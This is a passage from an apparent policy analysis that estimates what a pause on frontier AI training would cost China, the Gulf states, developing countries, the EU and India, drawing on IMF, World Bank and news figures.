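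| Term | Version China would probably prefer | Version it would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Washington eases them for permitted uses | Washington keeps tightening them during the pause |
| Level of the freeze | One ceiling for both, which China may train up to | Each country stops where it is |
| Research | A cap on training compute only | A ban on research into better models |
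| Chip making | Chinese factories may keep improving | Limits on output and on research into better chips |
| Start | Soon, if China expects the gap to widen | After American models have moved further ahead |
| End | A fixed date when both restart together | No end date, or an extension that Washington can block China from leaving |
| Inspections | Equal access to American and Chinese sites | Checks mainly on Chinese sites |

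Easing the chip controls is probably the most valuable concession to China. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". But more chips would help China to break the agreement. In Gan's model, when the follower's own research speed doubles to 27% of the leader's, with less diffusion, the last month of cooperation comes earlier, at 8.0 instead of 18.9. The United States might therefore refuse to sign an agreement that included this concession.

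Restricting the extra chips to inference would reduce this conflict. China could buy them for inspected data centres whose connections are too slow for large training runs, as the MIRI draft's bandwidth limits would allow. Chinese businesses would get more computing power to run existing models, while a secret training programme would gain little. This would work only if inspectors could detect when an owner moved the chips or upgraded the connections, and a buyer of thousands of chips might be able to hide a few hundred.

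Washington would find a common ceiling harder to accept. If the ceiling were set at the level of the best American model, China could catch up during the pause, in about a year under Gan's assumptions. If both countries had to stop at once, China would remain behind, although the economic cost might be only about 0.1% of GDP. Because the choice is almost entirely about security, money alone may not settle it.

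Limits on chip making could be the hardest part of a pause for China to accept. The MIRI draft would restrict chip factories and chip research, so China would spend the pause dependent on American-designed chips that the United States could cut off when the pause ended. A ban on training alone would let China keep working towards self-reliance, so it might accept a long halt to training more readily than a short halt to chip research.

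## Estimate the loss to Gulf investors

A halt to frontier training and research would probably cost the United Arab Emirates (UAE) no more than about 0.7% of GDP a year, and Qatar and Saudi Arabia 0.3% or less. All three governments own shares in American AI laboratories, are paying for data centres, and hope AI will replace some of their income from oil and gas. The shares would probably lose the most value, because their price depends on future models, whereas a finished data centre could keep running existing models.

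### Shares in American laboratories

Abu Dhabi invests in AI mainly through MGX, which the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched in 2024. MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which gives the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, has invested in xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

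Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and MGX ended the day with an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). The shares fell roughly 8.5% the next day. The stake must have been worth more than the gain, so MGX lost at least $1.7 billion on paper that day.

Most of Anthropic's value depends on growth. The listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, while its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If it could eventually keep 30% of its revenue as profit, and investors would pay 20 times yearly profit for a company that had stopped growing, its current revenue would justify a value of about $490 billion, or a third of the total. A halt would remove only part of the other two-thirds,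 because some of the expected growth would come from new customers for existing models.

| What happens to revenue in a halt | Fall in share price if growth resumes after five years | Fall if growth never resumes |
|---|---|---|
| It doubles on existing models, then stops growing | 11% | 35% |
| It stops growing at once | 22% | 68% |

The middle column assumes that investors require a return of 8% a year, as in the earlier example of a chip maker.

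No Gulf fund seems to publish the total value of its shares in AI laboratories. If we assume that investors in the UAE own $50 billion of these shares, investors in Qatar $10 billion and investors in Saudi Arabia $5 billion, a 22–68% fall in the shares' value would cost the UAE 2–6% of one year's GDP, Qatar 1–3% and Saudi Arabia 0.1–0.3%. These percentages use rounded GDP figures of $550 billion, $220 billion and $1.2 trillion. The loss would occur only once. If a fund pays out 4% of its assets each year, its annual payments to the UAE would fall by $0.4–1.4 billion, or at most 0.25% of GDP.

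Part of the Emirati loss would fall on foreign investors. MGX's new $49 billion fund includes money from investors in Asia, Europe and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. An analyst should ask MGX how much of each stake that fund owns.

A pause would affect the funds' other AI holdings differently. MGX has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, and in Databricks, which helps businesses build applications with their own data (Varghese 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Both could keep working with existing models. QIA has invested in Ayar Labs, which makes optical links between chips. Ayar could lose more than most if inspectors limited the bandwidth between chips, as the MIRI draft allows.

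### Money announced, contracted and spent

Gulf governments announce very large sums. In 2025 QIA planned to invest $500 billion in the United States over a decade, nearly as much as it owned, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). Saudi Arabia's pledge to the United States was $600 billion. Both probably cover far more than AI, and the announced AI programmes are much larger than the contracts signed for them.

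The first percentage in each table cell is a share of national GDP, and the second is a share of the main fund's assets. QIA has more than $580 billion in assets, according to Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. At the end of 2024, Mubadala had about $330 billion and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had about $900 billion.

| Programme | Announced | Contracted or under construction | Spent |
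|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | $150 billion (27%, 45%) | $30 billion (5.5%, 9%) | About $6 billion (1%, 2%) |
| MGX's AI investments worldwide | $100 billion (18%, 30%) | $49 billion (9%, 15%) | No total published |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | $90 billion (7.5%, 10%) | $2.5 billion (0.2%, 0.3%) | No total published |
| Qatar's venture with Brookfield | $20 billion (9%, 3.4%) | $3.4 billion (1.5%, 0.6%) | No total published |

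The estimate for the UAE starts with Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It costs $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. It is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which would cost about $150 billion at the same price per gigawatt. In October the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, so about a fifth of the $30 billion has probably been spent. Everything beyond the first gigawatt "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The foreign partners may also pay some of the cost.

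MGX aims to manage $100 billion in assets. Investors have promised its fund $49 billion, some of which it has already invested.

Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which would cost $90 billion at Stargate UAE's price. The largest contract is an 8.8 billion riyal ($2.3 billion) deal to build 250 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Humain and a partner have also awarded a building contract in Riyadh worth an estimated $200 million. The state oil company Aramco has bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, leaving PIF with 51%. Suppliers will earn that $2.6 billion only as Humain spends it.

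Other Humain deals are less firm than they look. In January a Saudi state fund offered Humain up to $1.2 billion on non-binding terms, and the two later signed loans worth $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The loans fund data centres, so adding them to the building contracts would count some of the money twice. Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia covers 84 megawatts of computing, but 70 of those megawatts still need final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

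### The Qatari project worth 9% of GDP

*Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that Moody's, the credit-rating agency, pointed to a $20 billion Qatar Investment Authority project for AI data centres, equal to 9% of Qatar's GDP. Using this figure as Qatar's exposure to a pause would overstate that exposure several times.

QIA's AI subsidiary, Qai, shares the venture with the investment firm Brookfield, so only part of the money is Qatar's. Brookfield (2025) said the venture would invest in "Qatar and select international markets" but gave neither a timetable nor the split between partners. If Qatar pays half over five years, its share is $2 billion a year, or 0.9% of GDP.

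The largest confirmed commitment so far is also outside Qatar. In November the partners agreed to put £2.5 billion ($3.4 billion) into a data centre at the Drax power station in England, according to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026). If a pause cancelled it, Britain, not Qatar, would lose the construction income. Qai's first deployment in Qatar is much smaller. It is installing chips in a data centre that the Qatari company MEEZA already operates, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026).

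The percentage could rise without any new investment. If Qatar's GDP shrank by 15.6%, as the IMF forecasts for 2026, and prices didn't change, the same $20 billion would be almost 11% of GDP.

### What each pause design would do

| Design | Laboratory shares | Gulf data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | Small loss, because better models arrive later | Construction continues more slowly |
| Cap on the largest runs | Moderate loss, smaller if better algorithms keep improving the models | Finished sites keep their users, and some planned sites lose theirs |
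| Same cap, with a ban on existing models above it | Laboratories lose most of their current revenue | Most AI customers disappear |
| Halt to frontier training and research | 11–22% with a trusted end date, up to 68% without one | Finished sites serve existing models, at first for lower rents |
| Same halt, with limits on chip output | Similar to a halt | Half-built sites may get no chips, while full ones may become more valuable |

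A halt would free chips that American laboratories now use for research, and competition from those chips could lower the rents that Gulf data centres charge. Suppose Stargate UAE's full gigawatt earned $8.5 billion a year, about what a similar American site costs to own and run. A 20% fall in rents would then cost its owners $1.7 billion a year, or 0.3% of the UAE's GDP. With only 200 megawatts running, the loss would be a fifth of that. Long contracts would shift some of the loss to tenants, and Humain plans to sign customers before it builds. But its first foreign customer, the cloud company Nebius, has so far signed only a preliminary deal for up to 50 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

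Local builders and suppliers would lose income from cancelled sites. Suppose that, without a pause, half of the planned capacity would be built within five years and a fifth of its cost would stay in the country. That would bring in about $2.4 billion a year in the UAE (0.4% of GDP), $1.8 billion in Saudi Arabia (0.15%) and $0.4 billion in Qatar (0.2%). If a pause cancelled all of this construction, the lost income and the lower payouts from AI laboratory shares would together come to 0.5–0.7% of GDP a year in the UAE, 0.2–0.3% in Qatar and less than 0.2% in Saudi Arabia. These totals leave out lower rents and slower productivity growth.

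### AI as a replacement for oil

Gulf governments want to export computing as they have exported oil. The National argues that the UAE's main advantage is speed, because state-backed companies plan power stations, grids and data centres together, while an American developer can wait years for a connection. Cheap energy matters less, since electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of an American data centre. A pause would make the Gulf less attractive to customers, because companies that ordered fewer chips could wait for American power.

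The power stations would keep much of their value because other customers could use the electricity. The UAE is building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project.

A pause would do less harm to the Gulf states' own use of AI. The UAE wants AI agents to deliver half of federal government services within two years, and existing models could probably do much of that work. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, thinks 70–80% of what businesses need does not require a very large model, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). The research institute he oversees has shifted from frontier models to smaller, specialised ones.

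Even those models might exceed a strict cap. The largest model in the institute's Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion weights. Training a model of that size would pass 10^24 operations after about 5 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token. That is a third of the tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1. The UAE might ask for a higher limit.

### The war with Iran

The war has probably cost the Gulf far more than a pause would. According to The Straits Times, the IMF expects GDP to shrink by 3.9% in the UAE in 2026 and by slightly less in Saudi Arabia, assuming that the Strait of Hormuz stays closed until March 2027. The forecast fall is much larger for Qatar, probably because it depends on gas tankers that must pass through the strait. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have oil pipelines that avoid it.

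Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that the UAE is now likely to spread the rest of its campus across many sites, with air defences and some buildings underground.

Smaller sites cost more and are better suited to inference than to large training runs. If the UAE rebuilds its plan around them, it will have less to lose from a ban on training. But officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. A treaty that required states to declare every large cluster would have to give inspectors access to those mountain sites, or China and the United States might suspect that the sites hid a training programme.

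War losses could make Gulf governments spend less on AI, and there are some signs of strain. Humain wants to rely less on its shareholders' money, and Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference after an attack on Riyadh's airport. But investment has mostly continued. An executive at Khazna, which builds the Abu Dhabi data centres, said the war had not delayed delivery, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). QIA bought more of Anthropic in May and agreed to the Drax project in November, both after the war began.

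Gulf governments may now value foreign AI shares more highly because they can sell them even when a strait is closed. A pause would then reduce the value of an asset meant to protect them when oil and gas income falls, so they might resist a pause more strongly than its cost in GDP suggests.

### What Gulf governments say about limits

Emirati officials oppose slowing AI development but support some rules. Al Bannai said in October that "nobody is going to slow down" and called for independent testing of frontier models. According to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said of the debate over slowing AI, "that train has left the station". He cited President Trump's determination not to lose a race with China.

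An American–Chinese pause would answer his objection about that race, but he has others. He also told CNBC that the UAE would not ask companies to stop and that holding back innovation was the wrong approach, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء*. He proposes narrower measures, with a firm deadline for global AI rules that would start with weapons that can kill without a human decision. He warned that a country that signs is at a disadvantage if its adversary doesn't. Saudi Arabia and Qatar do not appear to have taken a public position on a pause.

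### What capital, energy and sites are worth in a negotiation

Semafor reports that Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national-security grounds, then reversed its position. A pause would weaken the leverage this money gives Gulf investors, because laboratories that stopped training would need less funding. Anthropic also raised $107 billion in November from public and private investors, so it no longer depends on a few funds.

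Sites and energy would matter more if the Gulf states stayed outside the agreement. Finke's proposal covers only NATO members and China. A laboratory trying to avoid the limits might look for a country with spare power, money and finished data centres. The countries in the agreement would have reason to offer the UAE and Saudi Arabia something to prevent that.

However, both countries need American approval to import advanced chips. To get them, the UAE has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Washington could also require compliance with a pause. It would have much less influence over chips already installed in the Gulf, so the UAE's bargaining position will improve as it fills Stargate with chips.

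## Estimate the growth that developing countries would forgo

A five-year halt to frontier training and research would probably leave GDP in most developing countries 0.2–1% lower at the end of the five years than it would have been without the halt. That is roughly half the percentage loss that slower productivity growth would cause in the United States on the same assumptions. Most developing countries sell little AI hardware and own few AI shares, so slower productivity growth would be their main loss. The estimate could be far too low if future AI could do the work of the professionals these countries lack.

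### The hope of catching up

Rich countries took generations to train their teachers, doctors, engineers and administrators. Some hope AI could supply much of that expertise to poor countries within years, for example by letting a nurse do part of a specialist's work. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes the best-known version of this argument: that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

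The bank's own growth figures are much more modest. In the most optimistic scenario it cites, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. After ten years, an economy would be about 8% larger than without AI, or about two years ahead rather than ninety. GDP may not capture some of the benefit, since a child who learns to read this year won't add to output until much later.

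### What existing models can already do

In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. Most of the bank's examples use existing AI systems, which would keep running if frontier training halted.

| Scarce worker | Existing AI tool | Reported result |
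|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message in Ghana | Nearly a year of learning in eight months, for about $5 a student |
| Doctor | Eye screening for diabetics in Bangladesh | Nearly 40% more patients screened per day |
| Farm adviser | Nuru, a phone app that works offline | Better at diagnosing diseased leaves than agricultural officers |
| Administrator | An algorithm that assigns Kenyan court cases to mediators | Over 10,000 cases assigned a year, with more successful mediation |

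For engineers, the nearest equivalent is software that writes code, which lets people with little programming experience build simple applications.

There is little evidence on how well such tools work. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, according to the World Bank. In Kenya, an AI assistant for small businesses helped only those that were already doing well.

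Some failures come from poor local data, and developers could fix these during a pause. A medical tool used in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from high-income countries. The MIRI draft would allow further training of existing models up to 10^23 operations. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of local text would use about a twentieth of that limit.

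Other uses probably need better models. A clinic with no doctor needs AI that is reliable enough to use without a doctor checking it, so the places with the fewest experts may need the most capable AI. A pause would delay these uses. Miotti's proposed ban on existing models above the cap would also remove chatbots that rely on the largest models, though small single-purpose tools like a leaf scanner would probably remain available.

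### The IMF's model of uneven growth

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, modelled how AI could affect growth in different regions over ten years. They are IMF economists, and their model starts with this formula for a region's productivity gain:

Regional gain = benchmark gain × (regional preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × exposure) × access

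The benchmark is a country whose gain other studies have estimated. Exposure here is the share of workers in occupations that AI could affect most. Preparedness is the region's score on the IMF's AI preparedness index. Access is 1 if a region can freely get the chips, data and other technology it needs, and 0.5 if it faces restrictions.

For the part of the economy that includes schools, hospitals and government, low-income countries score 0.35 for preparedness and 0.47 for exposure, while the United States scores 0.77 and 0.67. Multiplying each pair of scores and dividing the low-income result by the American one gives low-income countries about 32% of the American productivity gain in these services.

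Cerutti and colleagues then put the productivity gains into a larger model that adds investment, trade, prices and government policy. They ran it with a low and a high assumption about AI's effect on productivity. The first column of numbers shows their results with unrestricted access. The second is a rough estimate of the gain lost in a five-year halt. It assumes that 60% of the ten-year gain arrives by year five, as it does for the world in their model, and, as before, that half of it needs new AI models.

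| Region | GDP gain from AI after ten years | Loss at the end of a five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8–5.4% | 0.5–1.6% |
| China | 1.2–3.5% | 0.4–1.1% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 1.1–3.2% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Emerging Asia and neighbours, including India and Russia | 1.0–3.0% | 0.3–0.9% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9–2.7% | 0.3–0.8% |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 0.7–2.2% | 0.2–0.7% |

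The loss would be higher under the World Bank's optimistic scenario, in which AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in developing countries. Losing half of that for five years would leave their GDP about 2% lower. In the same scenario, AI adds 2.4 points a year to growth in advanced economies.

None of these estimates includes lost exports of AI hardware. Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, but most of that comes from a few countries, such as China, Mexico and Malaysia.

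### Does a pause cost poor countries less?

If AI mainly benefits rich countries, a pause would probably cost poor countries less as a share of GDP. It might also slow the growth of the gap between rich and poor countries, though only by making both poorer than they would have been. But losing 0.5% of income can do more harm in a country where many people struggle to buy food.

The IMF model may also understate what poor countries could gain, because it measures exposure by the jobs people already have. A country with hardly any doctors has hardly any medical jobs for AI to affect, so it scores low on exposure. But the catch-up argument is about the doctors it lacks. If future AI could do their work cheaply, poor countries might gain more than rich ones, and so lose more from a pause.

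In the model, low-income countries' output gain is half that of the United States, although their productivity gain in services is only about a third as large. The difference probably comes partly from trade with richer countries that are growing faster. A pause could therefore cost a poor country some export income even if nobody there used AI.

Open AI models and cheaper access do not close the gap in the economic model, because its main scenarios already assume unrestricted access. They matter more as protection against losing access. In the restricted scenario, the model's measure of access falls to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. Under the high assumption, this reduces their GDP gain by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries.

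A pause could itself restrict access, because the MIRI draft bars chip sales to countries outside the agreement. These countries could probably still use models hosted elsewhere, so their losses might be smaller than in the restricted scenario. But a developing country could still lose about as much growth from being left outside as from the delay in better models.

Prices would also depend on how the pause is designed. Under a cap on the largest training runs, developers could keep finding cheaper ways to provide the same abilities, which might help poor users more than a new frontier model would. A ban on research would stop much of that progress, but any early fall in the price of renting computing power would help the many developing countries that rely on foreign data centres.

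Fewer good open-weight models might appear during a pause. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models with open weights has been falling since 2020. If the most capable models at the start of a pause were closed, poor countries might have to pay for access to them for years, without the usual hope that an open model would soon match them.

### What limits use today

Many people in developing countries could benefit more from electricity or a phone than from a better AI model. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet connection. In the same region, 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. People who cannot read can use AI through voice calls, which work on basic phones. These phones are much more common than smartphones in low-income countries, but they still need power and a network.

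Middle-income countries produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). But most of the world's people live in these countries, and a much smaller share of them use AI than in rich countries.

| Country group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 |
|---|---|
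| High-income | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

These figures leave out other chatbots, and use has probably grown since. They also count only internet users, so the share of the whole population is even smaller in poor countries.

Larger businesses in developing countries use AI at rates closer to those in rich countries. In a survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 workers used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of American firms. The survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, but more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. Firms that did not use AI most often gave a lack of knowledge or the cost as their reason.

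Government officials in poorer countries say that a lack of skills and poor connectivity hold back the use of AI in services such as schools and clinics, while poor data holds it back in office work. Many records are still on paper or scattered between agencies, and frontier models cannot use them until they are digitized and shared.

The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains between advanced and developing economies to how widely they adopt AI. That supports spending on adoption during a pause, but judging by the IMF model, better preparation alone would not make up for a long halt. Cerutti and colleagues tested what would happen if each developing country matched the best-prepared country in its group. For low-income countries, the preparedness index would rise from 0.38 to 0.48, increasing their productivity gain by about a quarter. If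 a halt had removed half of the original gain, that increase would bring the gain back to only about 63% of its original size.

### A two-year delay against two years of faster adoption

A hypothetical example shows when faster adoption could make up for a shorter delay. Suppose that using today's models everywhere they are useful would raise a country's GDP by 4%, and that each year of frontier progress adds half a percentage point to this potential gain. A low-use country now gets 10% of the potential gain and a high-use country gets 50%, and each country's share rises by four percentage points a year.

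Without a delay, the potential gain after five years is 6.5% of GDP, and the low-use country gets 30% of it, or 1.95% of GDP. A two-year delay at the frontier lowers the potential gain to 5.5%. If the country also speeds up adoption by two years, it gets 38% of that potential gain instead of 30%.

| GDP gain after five years | Low-use country | High-use country |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1.95% | 4.55% |
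| Two-year delay | 1.65% | 3.85% |
| Two-year delay, with adoption two years ahead | 2.09% | 4.29% |

The faster adoption is worth 0.44% of GDP to both countries. The delay costs the low-use country 0.30% and the high-use country 0.70%, so only the low-use country gains overall. With these numbers, faster adoption outweighs the delay for any country that would otherwise get less than 44% of the potential after five years.

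However, a pause does not provide the power lines or trained teachers that adoption requires. Without extra money for adoption, the low-use country loses 0.30%. A government could also speed up adoption without a pause and gain more, so the benefit of faster adoption counts in favour of a pause only if the agreement pays for it.

Delaying better models might also slow adoption, for instance if people were waiting for a chatbot that spoke their language well. If half of the growth in use depended on better models, a two-year delay would reduce the low-use country's gain to 1.43%. The same adoption programme would then raise it to 1.87%, slightly less than with no delay.

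### What developing countries have said about limits

Developing countries have generally asked for access to AI and a say in its rules, but they disagree about limits. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution proposed by China on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later, leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Ethiopia, called for the UN to lead AI governance and defended countries' right to development. A pause that banned existing models would conflict with the demand for access much more than one that delayed new models and widened access to current ones.

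China often presents itself as a defender of developing countries' interests, but it has frontier laboratories of its own, so its views are weak evidence of what Rwanda or Bangladesh would accept. In September its foreign ministry argued that exclusive blocs would hinder innovation, particularly in developing countries, according to Khaama Press. China has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

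Some developing countries have shown concern about the most capable models. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration set no limits on development, so they gave up nothing by signing it. Governments have debated binding limits on autonomous weapons. In 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty on these weapons, while India voted against a UN resolution on them.

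According to the World Bank, African policymakers are enthusiastic about using AI in public services but fear that it will widen the digital divide. The African Union has backed joint financing of regional data centres, and its members might accept a pause that kept chips available for such projects. But many governments may not have worked out what they want, since Rwanda is the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy.

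India has more reason to object. It subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers, and its company Sarvam AI trains its own models instead of only adapting foreign ones. A cap might stop Sarvam from ever reaching the frontier, and the GDP estimates do not include that loss. India also exports many of the office services that AI threatens, so its government would have to weigh the chance to build frontier models against the jobs a pause might protect.

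## Find the countries that would lose little or gain

A five-year halt to frontier training and research would probably cost the European Union 5–7% of one year's GDP in total, mostly through slower productivity growth. India would probably lose overall too, because growth at home is worth more to it than the service exports a halt would protect. The Philippines depends more on those exports and might gain overall. These estimates leave out the value of lower risk.

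### What the EU has at stake

People who think Europe would lose little usually argue that it owns little of the AI industry. In July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large computing centres, called AI gigafactories, with €10 billion ($11.65 billion) of public money, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026). That is less than 2% of the earlier estimate of one year's American data-centre spending.

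But Europeans also supply data centres, own shares in American AI companies and expect AI to make their businesses more productive. The table adds up what they would lose in these areas over five years, using a rounded EU GDP of $21 trillion.

| Loss | Share of one year's GDP | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing centres and AI start-ups | Up to 0.3% | Private money brings the gigafactories to €30 billion, half of which would have stayed in Europe. Private AI investment falls by 45%. |
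| Suppliers, including ASML | 0.5–0.6% | Europe makes 15% of the foreign equipment that American companies cancel, not counting Korean memory and TSMC's chips. |
| Savings invested in foreign AI companies | 0.8–2.5% | Europeans hold €1 trillion of these shares, which fall by 14–45%. |
| Slower productivity growth | 3.75% | Growth is a quarter of a point lower each year, as in the estimate for the world. |

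The €1 trillion savings figure is the least certain. The National reports that European companies cannot reach about €10 trillion of the continent's savings, and that a large part of this is invested abroad, some of it in American AI. The €1 trillion is based on the assumption that "some" means a tenth of the total. An analyst could replace it with data on pension fund and household holdings from the European Central Bank.

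Excluding the productivity row, the EU would lose 1.6–3.4% of a year's GDP, roughly a third of the comparable US loss of 5–9%. European businesses would still have to wait longer for better models, even though Europe owns few laboratories.

The productivity loss could be smaller than the table assumes. The Straits Times reported that in one of the IMF's October scenarios, faster adoption and investment add 0.6% to world GDP by 2029, with most of the gain going to the United States and China. If those two countries took two-thirds of it, all other countries together would gain only about 0.35% of their combined GDP. However, the scenario's baseline already includes some AI progress, and a pause would remove part of that too.

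Britain, Canada and Japan are also mainly users of frontier AI. On the OECD projection used earlier, GDP in the most exposed G7 economies would be 1.0–3.3% lower at the end of a five-year halt. Britain is probably one of them because it relies heavily on finance and other office work. Japan's loss, not counting hardware sales, could be half as large, at 0.5–1.6%, and Canada's is perhaps in between. Of the three, Britain has the most frontier research to lose, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

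### Time to adopt AI and reduce dependence

A pause would give businesses time to make better use of the models they have. Lee (2026) points out in *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* that electricity, the combustion engine and the internet took decades to raise productivity much, because firms had to reorganise, invest and train their workers. He thinks Europe's large industrial base may give it an advantage in adopting AI.

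Stable technology might help most where approval is slow. During a pause, a hospital that spends two years testing an AI system could use it for several years before a better one appeared. But hospitals can already keep a working system when a better one comes out, so this benefit may be small.

To make up for the productivity loss in the table, European businesses would have to get about twice as much growth from existing models as they otherwise would, which looks difficult. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says they already adopt AI at a similar pace to their American competitors, so Europe may have less catching up to do than poorer countries.

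Dependence on American AI is a bigger concern for European governments. According to The National, 70% to 80% of Europeans use American models. This year the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned of a "kill switch" that could be used to coerce or punish countries that depend entirely on others.

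A pause could make it less harmful for Europe if the United States cut off access to American models, though the United States would still be able to do so. European companies could run open-weight models in the new computing centres, where the United States could not turn them off. Without a pause, those models might soon fall behind the best American ones. If the best models stopped improving, a European substitute would stay useful for longer, and developers such as the French company Mistral might catch up.

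This depends on the terms of the pause. If every laboratory had to stop where it was, Mistral would remain behind. If the limit on chip output were tight, the gigafactories might not get their chips.

### What Europe and other middle powers have said

Von der Leyen gave the strongest official support for slowing down on 16 September, when she told the European Parliament that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how to support their efforts to "pace the frontier". *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, described this as backing calls for a pause, but she spoke only of slowing models that help to improve themselves and proposed no treaty or limit.

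In the same speech, she promised more computing power and European AI capabilities, particularly for national security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She also argued that Europe could come out ahead by using AI in factories, hospitals, farms and energy grids, even if others built the leading models. Her position fits fairly well with the calculation that Europe would lose less than America if the frontier slowed, but would still want the growth that AI brings.

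Other Commission officials have been less supportive. A day earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible for technology, had said a global agreement to slow down was unrealistic because someone would always want to go faster. She preferred international safety standards, according to Infobae's *Bruselas no ve realista un acuerdo global para ralentizar el desarrollo* (2026). The day before that, journalists had asked whether the Commission wanted frontier AI to speed up or slow down. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it favoured innovation that complied with the EU's AI Act, the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported. Members of the European Parliament gave von der Leyen's idea a mixed response, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe.

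European governments have reasons to stay quiet even if they would lose less than others. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France, Germany and Italy opposed rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, months after Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, had warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. A government may value the prospect of having its own frontier laboratory far more than the laboratory's current income.

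American pressure is another reason. In February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harm American companies. Kraus argues that leaders trying to calm relations with Washington may hesitate to push AI policies it dislikes. The EU sells far more to the United States than it invests in gigafactories, so even a small tariff could cost it more than cancelling the gigafactories would.

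Canada and Britain have moved closer to von der Leyen's position than to a pause. She named them as partners for evaluating and verifying advanced models, and their AI safety institutes had already agreed to work together. But Britain refused to sign the statement at the 2025 Paris summit, and the AI statement from the G7 meeting Canada hosted that year never used the word "safety". Japan passed a law promoting AI research and use. Most of this happened before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so these governments may have become more cautious since.

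### Service exports from India and the Philippines

India and the Philippines earn large sums from office work for foreign companies, such as writing software, answering customers' calls and processing insurance claims. Stronger AI could replace some of this work.

| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Annual exports | $203.7 billion | $40 billion |
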